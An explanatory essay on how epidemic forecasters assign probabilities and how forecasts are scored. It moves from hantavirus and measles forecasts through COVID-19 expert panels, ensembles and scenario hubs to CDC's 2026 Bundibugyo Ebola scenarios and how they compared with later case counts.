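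Past outbreaks rule out an even chance of a pandemic. According to WHO (2026), many people in Argentina and Chile have caught the virus without passing it on, and the known clusters typically arose from close and prolonged contact, often within households. None grew into a large-scale outbreak. If there had been, for illustration, ten such clusters, each with an even chance of becoming a pandemic, the probability that none became one would be 1 in 1,024.

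Another rule of Laplace's turns such a record into a probability. Suppose a forecaster at first thinks the share of clusters that become pandemics is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If she then sees *n* clusters and no pandemic, she should give the next cluster a 1/(*n* + 2) probability of becoming one, which is about 8% after ten clusters. So even a forecaster who starts with equal odds ends up far from 50/50 after a modest amount of data. She would probably go even lower, because new viruses of any kind rarely cause pandemics.

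Forecasters then consider the pathogen itself. In the largest known outbreak of Andes virus, in Argentina in 2018–2019, each case infected about two others until health workers began isolating patients and quarantining their contacts, so wider spread was possible. However, infected people typically pass the virus on only after acute symptoms begin, which makes quarantine easier than for many diseases. Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook 2025/26* (2026), a monthly update from a forecasting platform, gives this as a reason for low probabilities. Its reasons for caution are that the virus takes one to eight weeks to cause symptoms, one passenger had travelled while ill, and hospital staff in the Netherlands had broken safety protocols.

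On 15 May, Metaculus forecasters gave a 2% chance that WHO would declare hantavirus an international public health emergency in 2026, and a 15% chance that the outbreak would reach at least five people who had not been passengers. WHO declares such emergencies more readily than it calls a disease a pandemic. It declared COVID-19 an emergency almost six weeks before calling it a pandemic. The implied probability of a hantavirus pandemic was therefore below 2%.

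Prediction markets gave higher figures. Traders on these markets buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. Early in the outbreak, when WHO had identified at least five people with symptoms, the market Kalshi (2026) reported a 22.9% chance of an emergency declaration. The price for a pandemic of any kind in 2026 was 17%, down from 19.7% a month before, which suggests that traders did not think the cluster had made a pandemic much more likely. By 1 June the emergency contract had fallen to 7%, according to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*. In the same article, the epidemiologist Bill Hanage said that bets on a hantavirus pandemic "tell you something about how the public feels".

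By 2 July, WHO had counted 13 cases and three deaths, all among people who had travelled on the ship, and considered the outbreak contained. Forecasters who had given probabilities well below 50% were right to do so. But one event cannot show whether 2% or 22.9% was the better probability, especially since the two figures probably date from different weeks.

Evidence can also raise the probability of the bad outcome. In the same update, Metaculus forecasters gave an 80% chance that the United States would lose its official measles elimination status.

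### Percentiles and updates

Forecasters usually state percentiles when they predict a number, such as a count of cases. Metaculus forecasters expected a median of 3,498 American measles cases in 2026, with a 50% prediction interval of 2,850 to 4,445. The interval extends further above the median than below it because one large outbreak could add many cases. They gave a total above 10,000 less than a 3% chance. Authorities had confirmed 1,842 cases by 7 May. Giving equal odds to every total from 1,842 to 10,000 would have put the median at 5,921 and the chance of more than 4,445 cases at 68%, compared with the forecasters' 25%.

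When new evidence arrives, a forecaster should use *Bayes' rule* to multiply the probability of each outcome by how likely the evidence would be if that outcome were true, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. The rule also shows when a lack of new cases is reassuring. Suppose she thinks there is a 15% probability that the disease has spread beyond the ship, and any such spread would have a 90% chance of going unnoticed for two weeks. Two weeks without a case then lower her probability only to 14%. If the chance of going unnoticed for six weeks is 10%, six weeks without a case lower it to 2%.

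*International risk of secondary hantavirus clusters following MV Hondius outbreak* makes the same point about the real outbreak, where the long incubation period made the absence of further cases hard to interpret. Its model simulates chains of infection in which each case infects a random number of others, depending on how well a country traces and isolates contacts. The results suggest a low risk of sustained spread, though further clusters remained plausible under some conditions.

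### What equal odds costs

Researchers need a score to compare forecasts against equal odds. The *logarithmic score*, or log score, is ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The best possible score is 0, for a probability of 100%, and lower probabilities earn increasingly negative scores. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain that this score is *proper*, which means that forecasters have no incentive to report anything other than what they believe. Suppose a forecaster is right to think that a new wave has an 80% chance of arriving by winter. If she reports 80%, her average score is −0.50. Reporting 95% would lower it to −0.64, and reporting 50% would lower it to −0.69.

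Equal odds over *n* outcomes always scores −ln *n*, or −0.69 for two outcomes. On average, it scores lower than the correct probabilities by ln *n* minus their entropy, the measure of evenness that Jaynes used. This gap is 0.19 in the winter wave example. It is zero if the outcomes really are equally likely, and it grows as the evidence favours one of them more strongly. If the correct probability of a hantavirus emergency was 2%, answering 50% lowered the average score by 0.60.

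The forecaster's probability does not have to be exactly right to beat equal odds. A forecast of 2% scores better on average than one of 50% as long as the true probability is below about 17%. Above that, equal odds does better, because a 2% forecast scores so badly when the event happens. It would have scored −3.91 if WHO had declared an emergency. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity.

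The log score requires a probability for each possible outcome, but many teams only report intervals. For these, Bracher and colleagues recommend the *weighted interval score*, where lower is better. For a single interval, the score is its width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside. The penalty is 2/α times the distance from the outcome to the nearer end of the interval, where α is the probability left outside it. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so the penalty is ten times the distance. The weighted interval score combines the scores of several intervals with the error of the median:

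WIS = (½ × |outcome − median| + Σ (α/2) × interval score) / (*K* + ½),

where *K* is the number of intervals.

Suppose that next week's hospital admissions could be anything from 0 to 1,000. One forecaster has evidence for a number around 300, while another gives every number the same probability. With one 80% interval each, they score as follows:

| Forecast | Median | 80% interval | Score if 300 are admitted | Score if 600 are admitted |
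|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on evidence | 300 | 200–400 | 13 | 247 |
| Equal odds | 500 | 100–900 | 120 | 87 |

A forecaster who assigns equal odds can do better than one who knows more but is overconfident. If the evidence is sound, the informed forecaster does about nine times better. If it misleads her and 600 people are admitted, she does almost three times worse. She falls behind once admissions exceed 430, only 30 above the top of her interval.

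The two scores can also rank forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare a forecast with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31 with a narrower one that has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of about 27. If the outcome is 190, the first forecast gets the better log score because it gave 190 a slightly higher probability. The second gets the better weighted interval score because most of its range was closer to 190. A hospital preparing for the 95th percentile would have had 118 beds under the first forecast and 128 under the second, so the second would have been slightly more useful. Bracher and colleagues suggest using the log score where a single badly misguided forecast would have severe consequences.

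### Forty-one experts against an "unskilled forecaster"

McAndrew and Reich tested experts against such a benchmark at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Of the 72 modellers they invited, 41 took part. They ran 13 weekly surveys between 18 February and 11 May 2020, and an average of about 19 experts answered each one. The surveys contained 73 questions in total, 48 of which had outcomes that could later be checked. The experts relied on a mixture of models, experience and intuition, and the median expert put the share of intuition at 25%.

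For many questions, experts gave the smallest, most likely and largest possible values. McAndrew and Reich turned each answer into a triangular distribution that peaks at the most likely value and falls to zero at the other two. They compared these distributions with those of an "unskilled forecaster" that gave the same probability to every value between the lowest and highest numbers anyone on the panel proposed. For questions with a list of possible answers, it gave each answer the same probability. This benchmark still relied on some expertise, because people who knew the subject had supplied the range or list.

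In all five surveys about the number of American deaths by the end of 2020, the median expert beat the unskilled forecaster. But the unskilled forecaster gave equal odds to every outcome only in the three March surveys. In the two later surveys, experts stated percentiles, and the unskilled forecaster used the median of the experts' medians.

The March surveys also show how pessimistic equal odds can be. The panel's 90% interval on 30 March reached 1.7 million deaths, so at least one expert must have proposed a larger number. Spreading probability evenly from zero to 1.7 million would put the median at 850,000 and the probability of more than 250,000 deaths at 85%. The panel put that probability at only 46%, almost unchanged from mid-March. The eventual count was 336,802. The panel's medians across the five surveys, which ranged from 150,000 to just over 250,000, were too optimistic, but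 equal odds would have been too pessimistic by a much larger margin.

Whether the panel beats equal odds can still depend on how one divides the outcomes. If there are only two, more than 250,000 deaths or not, the panel's mid-March probability of 45% for the higher toll scores −0.80, slightly worse than the −0.69 of a coin flip. But the panel also split the lower outcome, giving 21% to a toll between 100,000 and 250,000 and 34% to a toll below that. With three outcomes, equal odds would give each a third and score −1.10, which is worse than the panel's −0.80.

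The unskilled forecaster beat the median expert in each of the first five surveys at predicting the number of confirmed cases at the end of the same week. In the first four, the panel's median was on average 51% below the confirmed count. Experts who guess too low can still score well if their range is wide enough, but a triangular distribution gives no probability to anything above the expert's largest value.

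Suppose the panel's answers run from 100 to 2,000 cases, and the count turns out to be 550. The unskilled forecaster gave this number a probability of about 0.05%. An expert whose lowest, most likely and highest values were 200, 300 and 500 gave it zero, so she scores worse than the unskilled forecaster, even though 300 is closer to 550 than the middle of the unskilled forecaster's range is. An expert who answered 200, 400 and 1,000 gave it about 0.19%, three and a half times as much as the unskilled forecaster.

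The median expert won seven of the remaining eight surveys, and from the fifth survey on, the panel's median missed by only 2.5% on average. From 9 March the experts received weekly feedback on their earlier answers, which may have helped. But the design cannot isolate the effect of feedback, because the question format changed in April, and growth in case numbers had also slowed by then.

The panel's combined forecasts were more reliable than its members' individual forecasts. They ranked in the top half of individual answers on 36 of 44 questions, and their average rank was higher than that of any expert who completed ten or more surveys, though they were rarely the best forecast. The combined 90% intervals contained the weekly case count even in the weeks when most experts did worse than the unskilled forecaster. An 80% interval from the same forecast is narrower and can miss a count that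 the 90% interval contains. Among 13 well-calibrated 80% intervals, two or three should miss.

McAndrew and Reich also asked the panel what would happen in three states under different policies. For Texas, the panel predicted a median of 1,358 cases a day in mid-June if the state continued to reopen and 825 if it did not. Texas continued to reopen, and the first prediction was off by 23%, the second by 54%. In Georgia and Washington, the prediction for the policy closer to what the state did was also more accurate. But matching states to scenarios took some judgment. Georgia had already begun to reopen, yet McAndrew and Reich matched it to the scenario without loosening because the state extended its stay-at-home orders for people at high risk.

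### Equal weights on forecasters

McAndrew and Reich gave every expert the same weight, which is different from giving every outcome the same probability. If one forecaster gives containment of an outbreak a 90% chance and another gives it 80%, equal weights give 85%, while equal odds would give 50%. An equally weighted average keeps the evidence the forecasters used and cancels out some of their individual errors. McAndrew and Reich also tried giving more weight to experts with better records, but this did not significantly improve accuracy, because the same experts did not consistently do well.

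Giving every model equal weight can recreate a version of the problem of splitting scenarios. If five teams submit nearly identical models, their shared view counts five times. In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that their methods do not correct for this. They suggest grouping similar models and including one summary per group, though someone would still have to decide which models are similar.

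The main alternative to the linear pool is *quantile averaging*, which averages forecasters' values at each percentile instead of their probabilities. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (Shandross, Howerton and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both methods with two bell-shaped forecasts, one with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the other with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 5. Both methods give a mean of 110. Quantile averaging produces another bell curve, with a standard deviation of 7.5 and a 95% interval of 95 to 125. The linear pool has a standard deviation of 12.7 and a 95% interval of about 84 to 128.

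The linear pool is wider because it includes the disagreement between forecasters, most of which quantile averaging leaves out. With equal weights, the pool's variance is the average of the forecasters' variances plus the average squared distance of their means from the combined mean. In the example, that is 62.5 + 100 = 162.5, so most of the variance comes from the disagreement.

Which method is better depends on why the forecasters disagree. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* argues that a linear pool makes sense if their disagreement is meaningful, and quantile averaging if it resembles sampling error, as when several people measure the same thing imprecisely. Suppose one team expects about 1,000 cases because it thinks a lockdown will work, and another expects about 16,000 because it thinks the lockdown will fail. Quantile averaging gives a forecast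 centred on 8,500, which neither team considers plausible. A linear pool keeps both teams' peaks and gives each a 50% probability.

Neither method is always better. Shandross and colleagues report that simple linear pools tend to be too wide for forecasts a few weeks ahead, which fits the expert panel's unbroken record on weekly cases. For longer-term COVID-19 predictions, where individual models were more overconfident, a linear pool that trimmed extreme values did best. Combining forecasts doesn't guarantee accuracy, and for West Nile virus in the United States, a historical average of case numbers beat most models and their combination.

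### Should better forecasters count for more?

Ray and colleagues tested performance weights on a much larger scale, using forecasts that many teams sent to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. The Hub combined them into an *ensemble*, a joint forecast from several models, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used it in its official communications. A *trained* ensemble gives more weight to models that have recently done well, while an *untrained* one treats all models equally.

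In the trained version, each model's weight is proportional to e^(−θ*s*), where *s* is its recent weighted interval score relative to a simple baseline and θ controls how much past performance matters. For two models with scores of 0.8 and 1.2, θ = 0 gives equal weights, θ = 1 gives 60% and 40%, and θ = 5 gives 88% and 12%. Each week, Ray and colleagues chose the θ that would have worked best over a recent period, usually the previous 12 weeks.

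While the researchers were developing the method, up to April 2021, the trained ensembles did better for both cases and deaths. The researchers then stopped changing the method and tested it on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. It still improved forecasts of deaths but made forecasts of cases worse. In Europe, it did worse than an equally weighted median for both cases and deaths. The European ensembles were also at a disadvantage because many teams there submitted forecasts for only a few countries, and for many countries the trained ensemble contained only a few models.

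Ray and colleagues think the difference between cases and deaths arose because cases rise before deaths do. A model that forecasts deaths well can keep doing so by using cases as an early signal, but no comparable signal precedes a rise in cases. In July 2021, only one model in the Hub predicted the rapid growth of the Delta wave. The trained ensemble began to give that model more weight, but a few weeks later, as the wave was subsiding, the same model had the worst score of all. Past performance is therefore a poor guide when different models do well at different stages of an epidemic. Capping the weight of any one model at about 30% greatly improved the case forecasts, but Ray and colleagues tested the cap on data they had already seen.

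Their most consistent result was that the equally weighted median usually had a better average score, and often a much better worst score, than the equally weighted mean. A single extreme forecast can shift a mean a lot, but it barely affects a median. In February 2021, for example, Ohio reported a backlog of old deaths all at once, and some models extrapolated the spike into enormous forecasts. The Hub had already switched in July 2020 from averaging percentiles to taking their median.

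### Human judgment against models

In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues asked whether models add anything to the judgment of the people who build them. From October 2020 to March 2021, researchers and volunteers used a web application to forecast cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead. Bosse and colleagues combined these forecasts into a crowd forecast and compared it with an ensemble of, on average, five models from other teams.

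For cases two weeks ahead, the crowd's weighted interval score was 11% better than the ensemble's, but for deaths it was 26% worse. When cases in Germany peaked in November, the crowd adapted fastest, possibly because its members knew about the partial lockdown and new, stricter testing rules. Models did better on deaths, which follow from earlier cases in a way that is easier to capture with equations than to judge by intuition. However, the crowd was small. A typical forecast combined six people's predictions, most of the 32 participants submitted only once, and the only two who took part every week were study authors.

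The crowd was also overconfident. Its 90% intervals contained only 55% of the case counts two weeks ahead and 38% four weeks ahead. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19*, found similar overconfidence among individual British experts. McAndrew and Reich's panel was underconfident about weekly cases, and how each study combined answers may explain part of the difference. Bosse and colleagues averaged percentiles, which discards most of the disagreement between participants, while McAndrew and Reich used a linear pool, which keeps it. The panel also forecast less than a week ahead, so the two records are not directly comparable.

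People may have less of an advantage over computer models when a disease is new to a region. Bosse and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Farrow and colleagues, in which human forecasters beat the models for two American influenza seasons but did slightly worse for the 2014–2015 outbreak of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease then largely unknown in the Americas.

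## Scenarios that carry no probabilities

Forecasters sometimes have no good way to weigh the possible outcomes. They can then describe several futures, project each one separately and decline to say which is likelier, as the IPCC did with its emissions scenarios. The probability of a large epidemic depends on two things:

P(large) = Σ P(large | scenario) × P(scenario),

where the sum runs over all the scenarios that could happen. Modellers supply the first factor in each term, the probability of a large epidemic if that scenario comes true. They leave the second factor blank, so a set of scenario projections does not give the probability of a large epidemic until somebody fills in the weights.

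### The case for leaving the weights out

The best reason to leave probabilities out of scenarios is that the outcome depends on what the government chooses to do. Suppose an outbreak will kill 1,000 people if the government locks down and 10,000 if it does not, and a forecaster puts the chance of a lockdown at 80%. Her mean forecast is 2,800 deaths, which matches neither outcome. It is also of little use to the minister who has to decide on the lockdown, because it depends on a guess about his own decision. He needs to know that a lockdown would save 9,000 lives.

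A second reason is that some events are very hard to foresee. In early 2021 modellers had almost no record to help them estimate how soon a new variant of the coronavirus would displace the existing ones, or how easily it would spread. They could still work out what a variant with given properties would do.

This second argument is weaker than the first. A virus does not make decisions that a probability might affect, and modellers who pick a "low" and a "high" value for a variant's transmissibility have already judged which values are plausible. Readers tend to give no weight to anything the modellers leave out. Omitting probabilities therefore removes only some of the forecaster's judgment and makes the rest harder to see.

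### Fourteen rounds of four scenarios

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub gives the best evidence on how such projections perform. Starting in December 2020, it brought together teams of modellers, and it published 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) compared these projections with what happened.

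Each round had four scenarios. From the second round on, the organisers chose two important unknowns, set two levels for each and made each combination a scenario. In the summer of 2021, for example, they combined higher or lower vaccination coverage with a more or less transmissible Delta variant. Between four and nine teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths for each scenario, 12 to 52 weeks ahead. The Hub combined their results in a linear pool, and from the fourth round it left out the highest and lowest values.

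A scenario projection can fail because its assumptions don't come true or because the model is wrong, and Howerton and colleagues tried to separate the two causes. They first checked whether the real value of each unknown fell between the two levels used in the scenarios, and found that it did for 14 of the 19 unknowns they could check. Some of the misses involved vaccination, even though planners knew a good deal about it. Both vaccination levels were too low in one round and too high in another.

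New variants were a bigger problem. In 7 of the 14 rounds, a variant that the organisers had not anticipated became dominant, on average 22 weeks (median 16) into the projection period. An average of five weeks also passed between the final choice of scenarios and publication, because the teams needed time to run their models. Omicron arrived before one further round could be published, and the Hub never released that round. From early 2022 the organisers' scenarios included a hypothetical variant able to evade immunity, and no later variant invalidated a round.

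To test the models themselves, Howerton and colleagues discarded the weeks after an unanticipated variant took over and kept only the scenarios closest to what happened. That left 31% of the original material. The Hub's 95% intervals contained 79% of the remaining weekly case counts, compared with 40% for the typical single model, and the results for hospital admissions and deaths were almost the same. Combining the models clearly helped. Still, outcomes fell outside the Hub's intervals about four times as often as they should have, so Howerton and colleagues are generous in describing its coverage as near its target. They also chose the closest scenarios with hindsight, which nobody using the projections at the time could do.

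Scenarios with the right assumptions did not always produce the best projections, even when they were chosen with hindsight. With sound models, the selected weeks and scenarios should have scored better than the rest. They did so in 24 of 42 comparisons. In the other 18, a scenario further from the truth, or one that a new variant had already overtaken, did as well or better. The Delta rounds performed worst, although most estimates put Delta's transmissibility between the two assumed levels. Vaccine protection faded faster than expected, and people changed their behaviour when cases were low in early summer. The first Omicron rounds did very well, probably because early data from South Africa had informed the scenarios and behaviour stayed fairly stable.

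The Hub's weighted interval scores were 39% to 58% better than those of a simple model in which numbers stayed at their current level. They were 41% to 104% worse than those of ordinary four-week-ahead forecasts, but those forecasts could use much more recent data. Neither method predicted changes of direction well. When cases, admissions or deaths were rising, the Hub's median projection showed a rise only 24% of the time.

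Such errors matter less for some decisions. Two of the later rounds helped American officials decide in September 2022 to recommend updated boosters for a wide range of ages. The officials needed the difference between projections with and without the boosters, and an error that affects both equally cancels out. Howerton and colleagues did not test how accurate those differences were, and such a test would be difficult because nobody can observe both outcomes.

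### How readers fill in the blanks

A hospital manager ordering beds needs to know how likely each scenario is, because she cannot decide how many to order from the differences between scenarios alone. If the modellers do not give probabilities, she has to guess them.

Experiments suggest that such guesses start close to equal odds. In 2003 the psychologists Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked people how likely it was that the next Sunday would be the hottest day of the week. One wording set Sunday against the rest of the week, and another suggested a choice among seven days. People who read the first wording gave higher probabilities, because they leaned towards one in two rather than one in seven. In 2005 Fox and the decision analyst Robert Clemen found the same tendency in further studies. They concluded that people typically start by giving each listed outcome the same probability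 and then adjust too little. Knowledge of the subject reduced the effect, but even leading experts in decision analysis were susceptible to it.

These participants judged listed events, not epidemic projections, so the size of the effect for projections is uncertain. But a reader who sees a table with four cells may be inclined to give each one 25%. Howerton and colleagues used equal weights when two scenarios seemed about equally close to reality and they had no data to choose between them.

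Other readers do the opposite and treat one scenario as the forecast, as happened with two well-known projections in the spring of 2020.

### Two projections from March 2020

The Imperial College study of 16 March, *Report 9*, became famous for its 2.2 million American and 510,000 British deaths. Ten days later the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington published the figure of 81,000 American deaths that the federal government used. Both numbers depended on assumptions about policy, and these were almost opposites:

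| | Imperial College, uncontrolled epidemic | IHME, late March |
|---|---|---|
| Government measures | None | Strict distancing in every state within a week, then kept in place |
| People's own behaviour | Unchanged | Not modelled separately |
| Why the epidemic ends | Too few people left to infect | Deaths follow a curve that falls as it rose |
| American deaths | 2.2 million | 81,000 by early August |

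Many people read the Imperial figures as a prediction of catastrophe. On 25 March Neil Ferguson, who led the study, told a parliamentary committee that British deaths would probably stay below 20,000 now that the country was in lockdown. The report had already given totals in the thousands and tens of thousands for its strictest packages of measures, but some commentators took his estimate as an embarrassing retreat from half a million. Ferguson replied that his assessment had not changed substantially. The estimate proved too optimistic, as the confirmed British toll passed 40,000 in early June.

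The estimate of 2.2 million American deaths remains untested, because it was for a country that did nothing about the virus. More than a million Americans eventually died of COVID-19, but that was over several years, with restrictions, voluntary caution and, from the end of 2020, vaccines.

People read the IHME model as good news, especially after 8 April, when the institute lowered its central estimate to about 60,000 deaths. That month, President Donald Trump told reporters the toll was heading for 50,000 or 60,000. The actual count passed 60,000 at the end of April and had passed 150,000 by early August.

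States reopened, contrary to the model's assumptions, which explains much of the summer's toll but not the first 60,000 deaths. Georgia, one of the earliest states to reopen, let some businesses open on 24 April, and deaths follow infections by about three weeks. Most of the people who died in April had caught the virus in places such as New York and New Jersey, where strict measures were in force. The fault therefore lay largely in the model. IHME had fitted a symmetrical curve to daily deaths, partly because deaths in Wuhan had declined quickly, but American deaths fell much more slowly than they had risen. In early May IHME changed its method, took the reopening into account and nearly doubled its estimate, from about 72,000 to about 134,000.

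Researchers can check a conditional projection when its condition holds long enough to affect the outcome. In April 2020, IHME's condition roughly held in the places where most deaths were occurring. The condition for Imperial's projection of an uncontrolled epidemic never held in Britain or the United States.

### The reasonable worst case

British governments have long planned for emergencies with a single severe scenario for each kind of risk, called the reasonable worst case. Officials leave out extremes they consider too improbable to plan for. The scenario gives hospitals, councils and the police a common set of numbers to prepare for, and nobody has to agree on a full range of probabilities first.

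The UK government's 2017 National Risk Register contained two relevant entries. One described an influenza pandemic in which up to half the population would fall ill and as many as 750,000 people would die. The other described a new infectious disease in which several thousand people would fall ill and up to 100 would die. COVID-19, a new infectious disease, killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, which is over 2,000 times the worst case for its category but less than a third of the worst case for influenza.

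In its first report, in July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that this system had prepared the country for the wrong pandemic. Planners had concentrated on influenza, and on coping with illness and deaths instead of preventing its spread. The Inquiry recommended that governments stop relying on single reasonable worst cases and assess a wider range of scenarios, including ways to prevent an emergency as well as its consequences. Planning for more deaths would not have solved this problem, because the old plan was already pessimistic, at 750,000 influenza deaths, yet gave officials little help with mass testing or quarantine.

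The label also stays the same when a worst case stops being unlikely. In late February 2020, British government advisers were using a reasonable worst case in which 80% of the population caught the virus and 1% of those infected died, which meant more than half a million deaths. Less than three weeks later, Ferguson and colleagues arrived at nearly the same number as their central estimate for an epidemic without controls. The Inquiry's second report, published in November 2025 and devoted to political decisions, called February 2020 "a lost month" and judged the response "too little, too late". Having a severe scenario did not make the governments of the United Kingdom act on it in time.

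### The Ebola scenarios of June 2026

On 15 May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda declared outbreaks of Bundibugyo virus disease, a form of Ebola with no approved vaccine or treatment. Three weeks later the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (Mooring, Koval and colleagues, 2026), which presented twelve scenarios.

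Mooring and colleagues' model starts each simulated outbreak with one infected person, who infects a random number of others, who infect others in turn. By 24 May, Congo had reported 10 confirmed and 223 suspected deaths, but nobody knew the true total, so the researchers tried 50, 100 and 200. For each total, they kept 500 simulations that had reached it by that date, then ran these forward to 22 August with 20%, 50%, 70% or 95% of patients isolated. An isolated patient infects nobody else, but isolation begins an average of two days after symptoms do.

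The median *R*₀ in the simulations was 2.51. If isolation took effect at once, isolating a share *x* of patients would reduce the reproduction number to 2.51 × (1 − *x*). This simplified formula explains most of the difference between the scenarios. With 50 deaths assumed, the results were:

| Patients isolated | Approximate reproduction number | Simulations with at least 20,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
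| 20% | 2.0 | 65% |
| 50% | 1.3 | 17% |
| 70% | 0.75 | 1% |
| 95% | 0.13 | 0% |

The two-day delay makes the real reproduction numbers somewhat higher. A larger outbreak at the start also makes the results worse. With 100 deaths assumed and 20% of patients isolated, 76% of simulations reached 20,000 cases. With 200 deaths assumed, 42% of simulations reached 10,000 cases even when 70% of patients were isolated.

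Mooring and colleagues gave no probabilities for the four levels of isolation, and the overall risk depends heavily on those probabilities. If all four levels are equally likely, the chance of at least 20,000 cases is 21%. But the team included the 95% level only to find a lower bound for transmission, and if the other three levels are equally likely, the chance is 28%. For a reader who is sure that only 20% of patients will be isolated, it is 65%.

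At the press briefing recorded in CDC's *Update on Ebola Outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026), the agency's head of forecasting, Jason Asher, told reporters, "A scenario is not a forecast. It is a planning tool." The first reporter then asked which of the four levels matched the situation on the ground, and the second asked whether it was 20%. Satish Pillai, who led CDC's Ebola response, answered that nobody knew the exact share but that it appeared to be at the lower end. He thus gave a rough weight to scenarios that the written report had left unweighted.

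Asher also made a slip that changed the meaning of the main result. He said that more than 20,000 cases occurred in two out of three "scenarios", but in the report, this happened in two out of three simulations within one scenario. His version suggests that most of the futures CDC considered were disastrous, but in the set he was presenting, only one of the four levels of isolation was.

The news coverage mostly followed the worst scenario. KSJD (2026), an American public radio station, opened its story by saying the outbreak could bring 20,000 cases and at least 4,000 deaths within three months, and gave the condition about isolation further down. Benadjaoud (2026), in *Ebola outbreak could exceed 20,000 cases in 3 months*, wrote of a "strong likelihood" without urgent action. Céline Gounder, a physician and journalist who had attended the briefing, gave the number and its condition together.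 In *CDC Says the Outbreak Could Reach 20,000 Cases. Here’s What That Means*, she reported a 65% chance if isolation stayed at the level that CDC believed was closest to current conditions. That is a fair reading of the table combined with Pillai's answer, but it is not a forecast, because the 65% also depends on there having been 50 deaths by 24 May, on the assumed *R*₀ and on people taking no precautions of their own.

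According to Newsday, CDC officials also said that isolating 50% or 70% of patients could bring the number of cases to "more like 10,000". With the headline figure, this gave the public a range of 10,000 to more than 20,000 cases, depending on how many patients were isolated. The lower figure covers two quite different scenarios. In the main set of simulations, 17% of those with 50% isolation still reached 20,000 cases, while 94% of those with 70% isolation stayed below 10,000.

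CDC had handled the lack of probabilities differently the year before, during a smaller Ebola outbreak in Congo's Kasai province. In October, CDC's *Scenario assessment* (2025) identified which of its scenarios the outbreak was following most closely, based on listed indicators and expert judgment, but gave no percentages. The agency updated this assessment as the outbreak went on.

### What the count in August can test

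The simulations ended on 22 August, so the projection should be compared with the totals on that date. By then Congo had confirmed 5,514 cases and 2,642 deaths, according to WHO's *Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026). WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reported 6,757 cases by 7 September, about three months after CDC published its report. Xinhua's *Ebola cases surpass 12,000 in DR Congo as outbreak remains acute* (2026) reported that confirmed cases passed 12,000 only in late November, and they reached 12,550 by 2 December, according to WHO. These later totals do not directly test the projection, which did not extend beyond August.

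The projection of 20,000 cases was far above the official count, partly because it included every case, while the official count includes only laboratory-confirmed ones. In August, Yap Boum of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that 30–40% of cases were being detected and reported, according to Health Policy Watch. If he was right, there had been about 14,000 to 18,000 cases by 22 August, so the projection was only somewhat too pessimistic.

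The correction also reverses which scenario the count favours. With 20% of patients isolated, 15% of simulations ended below 10,000 cases and 20% ended between 10,000 and 20,000. With 70% isolated, the figures were 94% and 5%. A true total of about 5,500 falls in the lower range, which was six times as probable with 70% isolated. A total between 14,000 and 18,000 falls in the higher range, which was four times as probable with 20% isolated. The favoured scenario therefore depends on the share of cases detected, which nobody knows precisely.

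Deaths are a little easier to count, because officials often notice fatal cases more reliably than mild ones. With 20% isolation, 69% of simulations had at least 4,000 deaths, compared with the 2,642 that Congo confirmed. The true toll reached 4,000 if officials confirmed fewer than two-thirds of the deaths. That is plausible, but no direct measurement supports it.

The condition is also uncertain, because no agency published the share of patients isolated within two days. Health workers cannot isolate patients they have not found, so if they detected 30–40% of cases, they isolated at most that share. In the week to 23 August, 57% of the confirmed deaths WHO recorded occurred outside Ebola treatment facilities, which also suggests that isolation was low. The share isolated was probably below the 50% assumed in one scenario and may have been close to the 20% assumed in the other. An outcome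 of 14,000 to 18,000 cases would not be surprising under either scenario.

The pace of the outbreak is stronger evidence against the model. In the model, the reproduction number stays above 1 with 20% or even 50% isolation, so cases keep growing exponentially. In the three weeks to 23 August, WHO counted 1,782 new cases, or 85 a day, 3% fewer than in the three weeks before. From then until 2 December, new cases averaged about 69 a day. WHO warned in August against reading too much into the small decline, because reports arrive late and many cases go unnoticed. Laboratories had spare capacity, though, so a shortage of tests does not explain why the count stopped accelerating. If health workers detected a roughly constant share of cases, each case was infecting about one other person.

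To bring the reproduction number down from 2.51 to 1, health workers would have to isolate about 60% of patients at once, far more than they appear to have found. Some other assumption was probably too pessimistic, most likely *R*₀. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control's *Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread* (17 June 2026) pointed out that an earlier outbreak of the same virus had an estimated *R*₀ of only 1.37, and that CDC might therefore be overestimating infections. At that value, isolating 27% of patients would be enough. The same review cited estimates of 1.29 to 3.06 for the new outbreak, so CDC's value was high but not unreasonable at the time. Mooring and colleagues had also left out people's own precautions, such as avoiding the sick, and acknowledged that these might limit the outbreak.

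The evidence thus counts against some of the model's inputs but does not show that 65% was the wrong answer to the question CDC asked. That figure assumed 50 deaths by 24 May, 20% isolation and no other change, and the actual outbreak may have differed on all three. The warning itself may have brought in help that reduced the toll. Even if every condition had held, a single outbreak with fewer than 20,000 cases would not refute the 65% figure, since 35% of the simulations also stayed below 20,000.

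A less quoted part of the CDC report was more accurate. Mooring and colleagues warned that with little isolation, the outbreak could become the second largest Ebola outbreak in history within three months. By 22 August it had become the second largest, passing the roughly 3,400 cases of the 2018–2020 outbreak in the same region.

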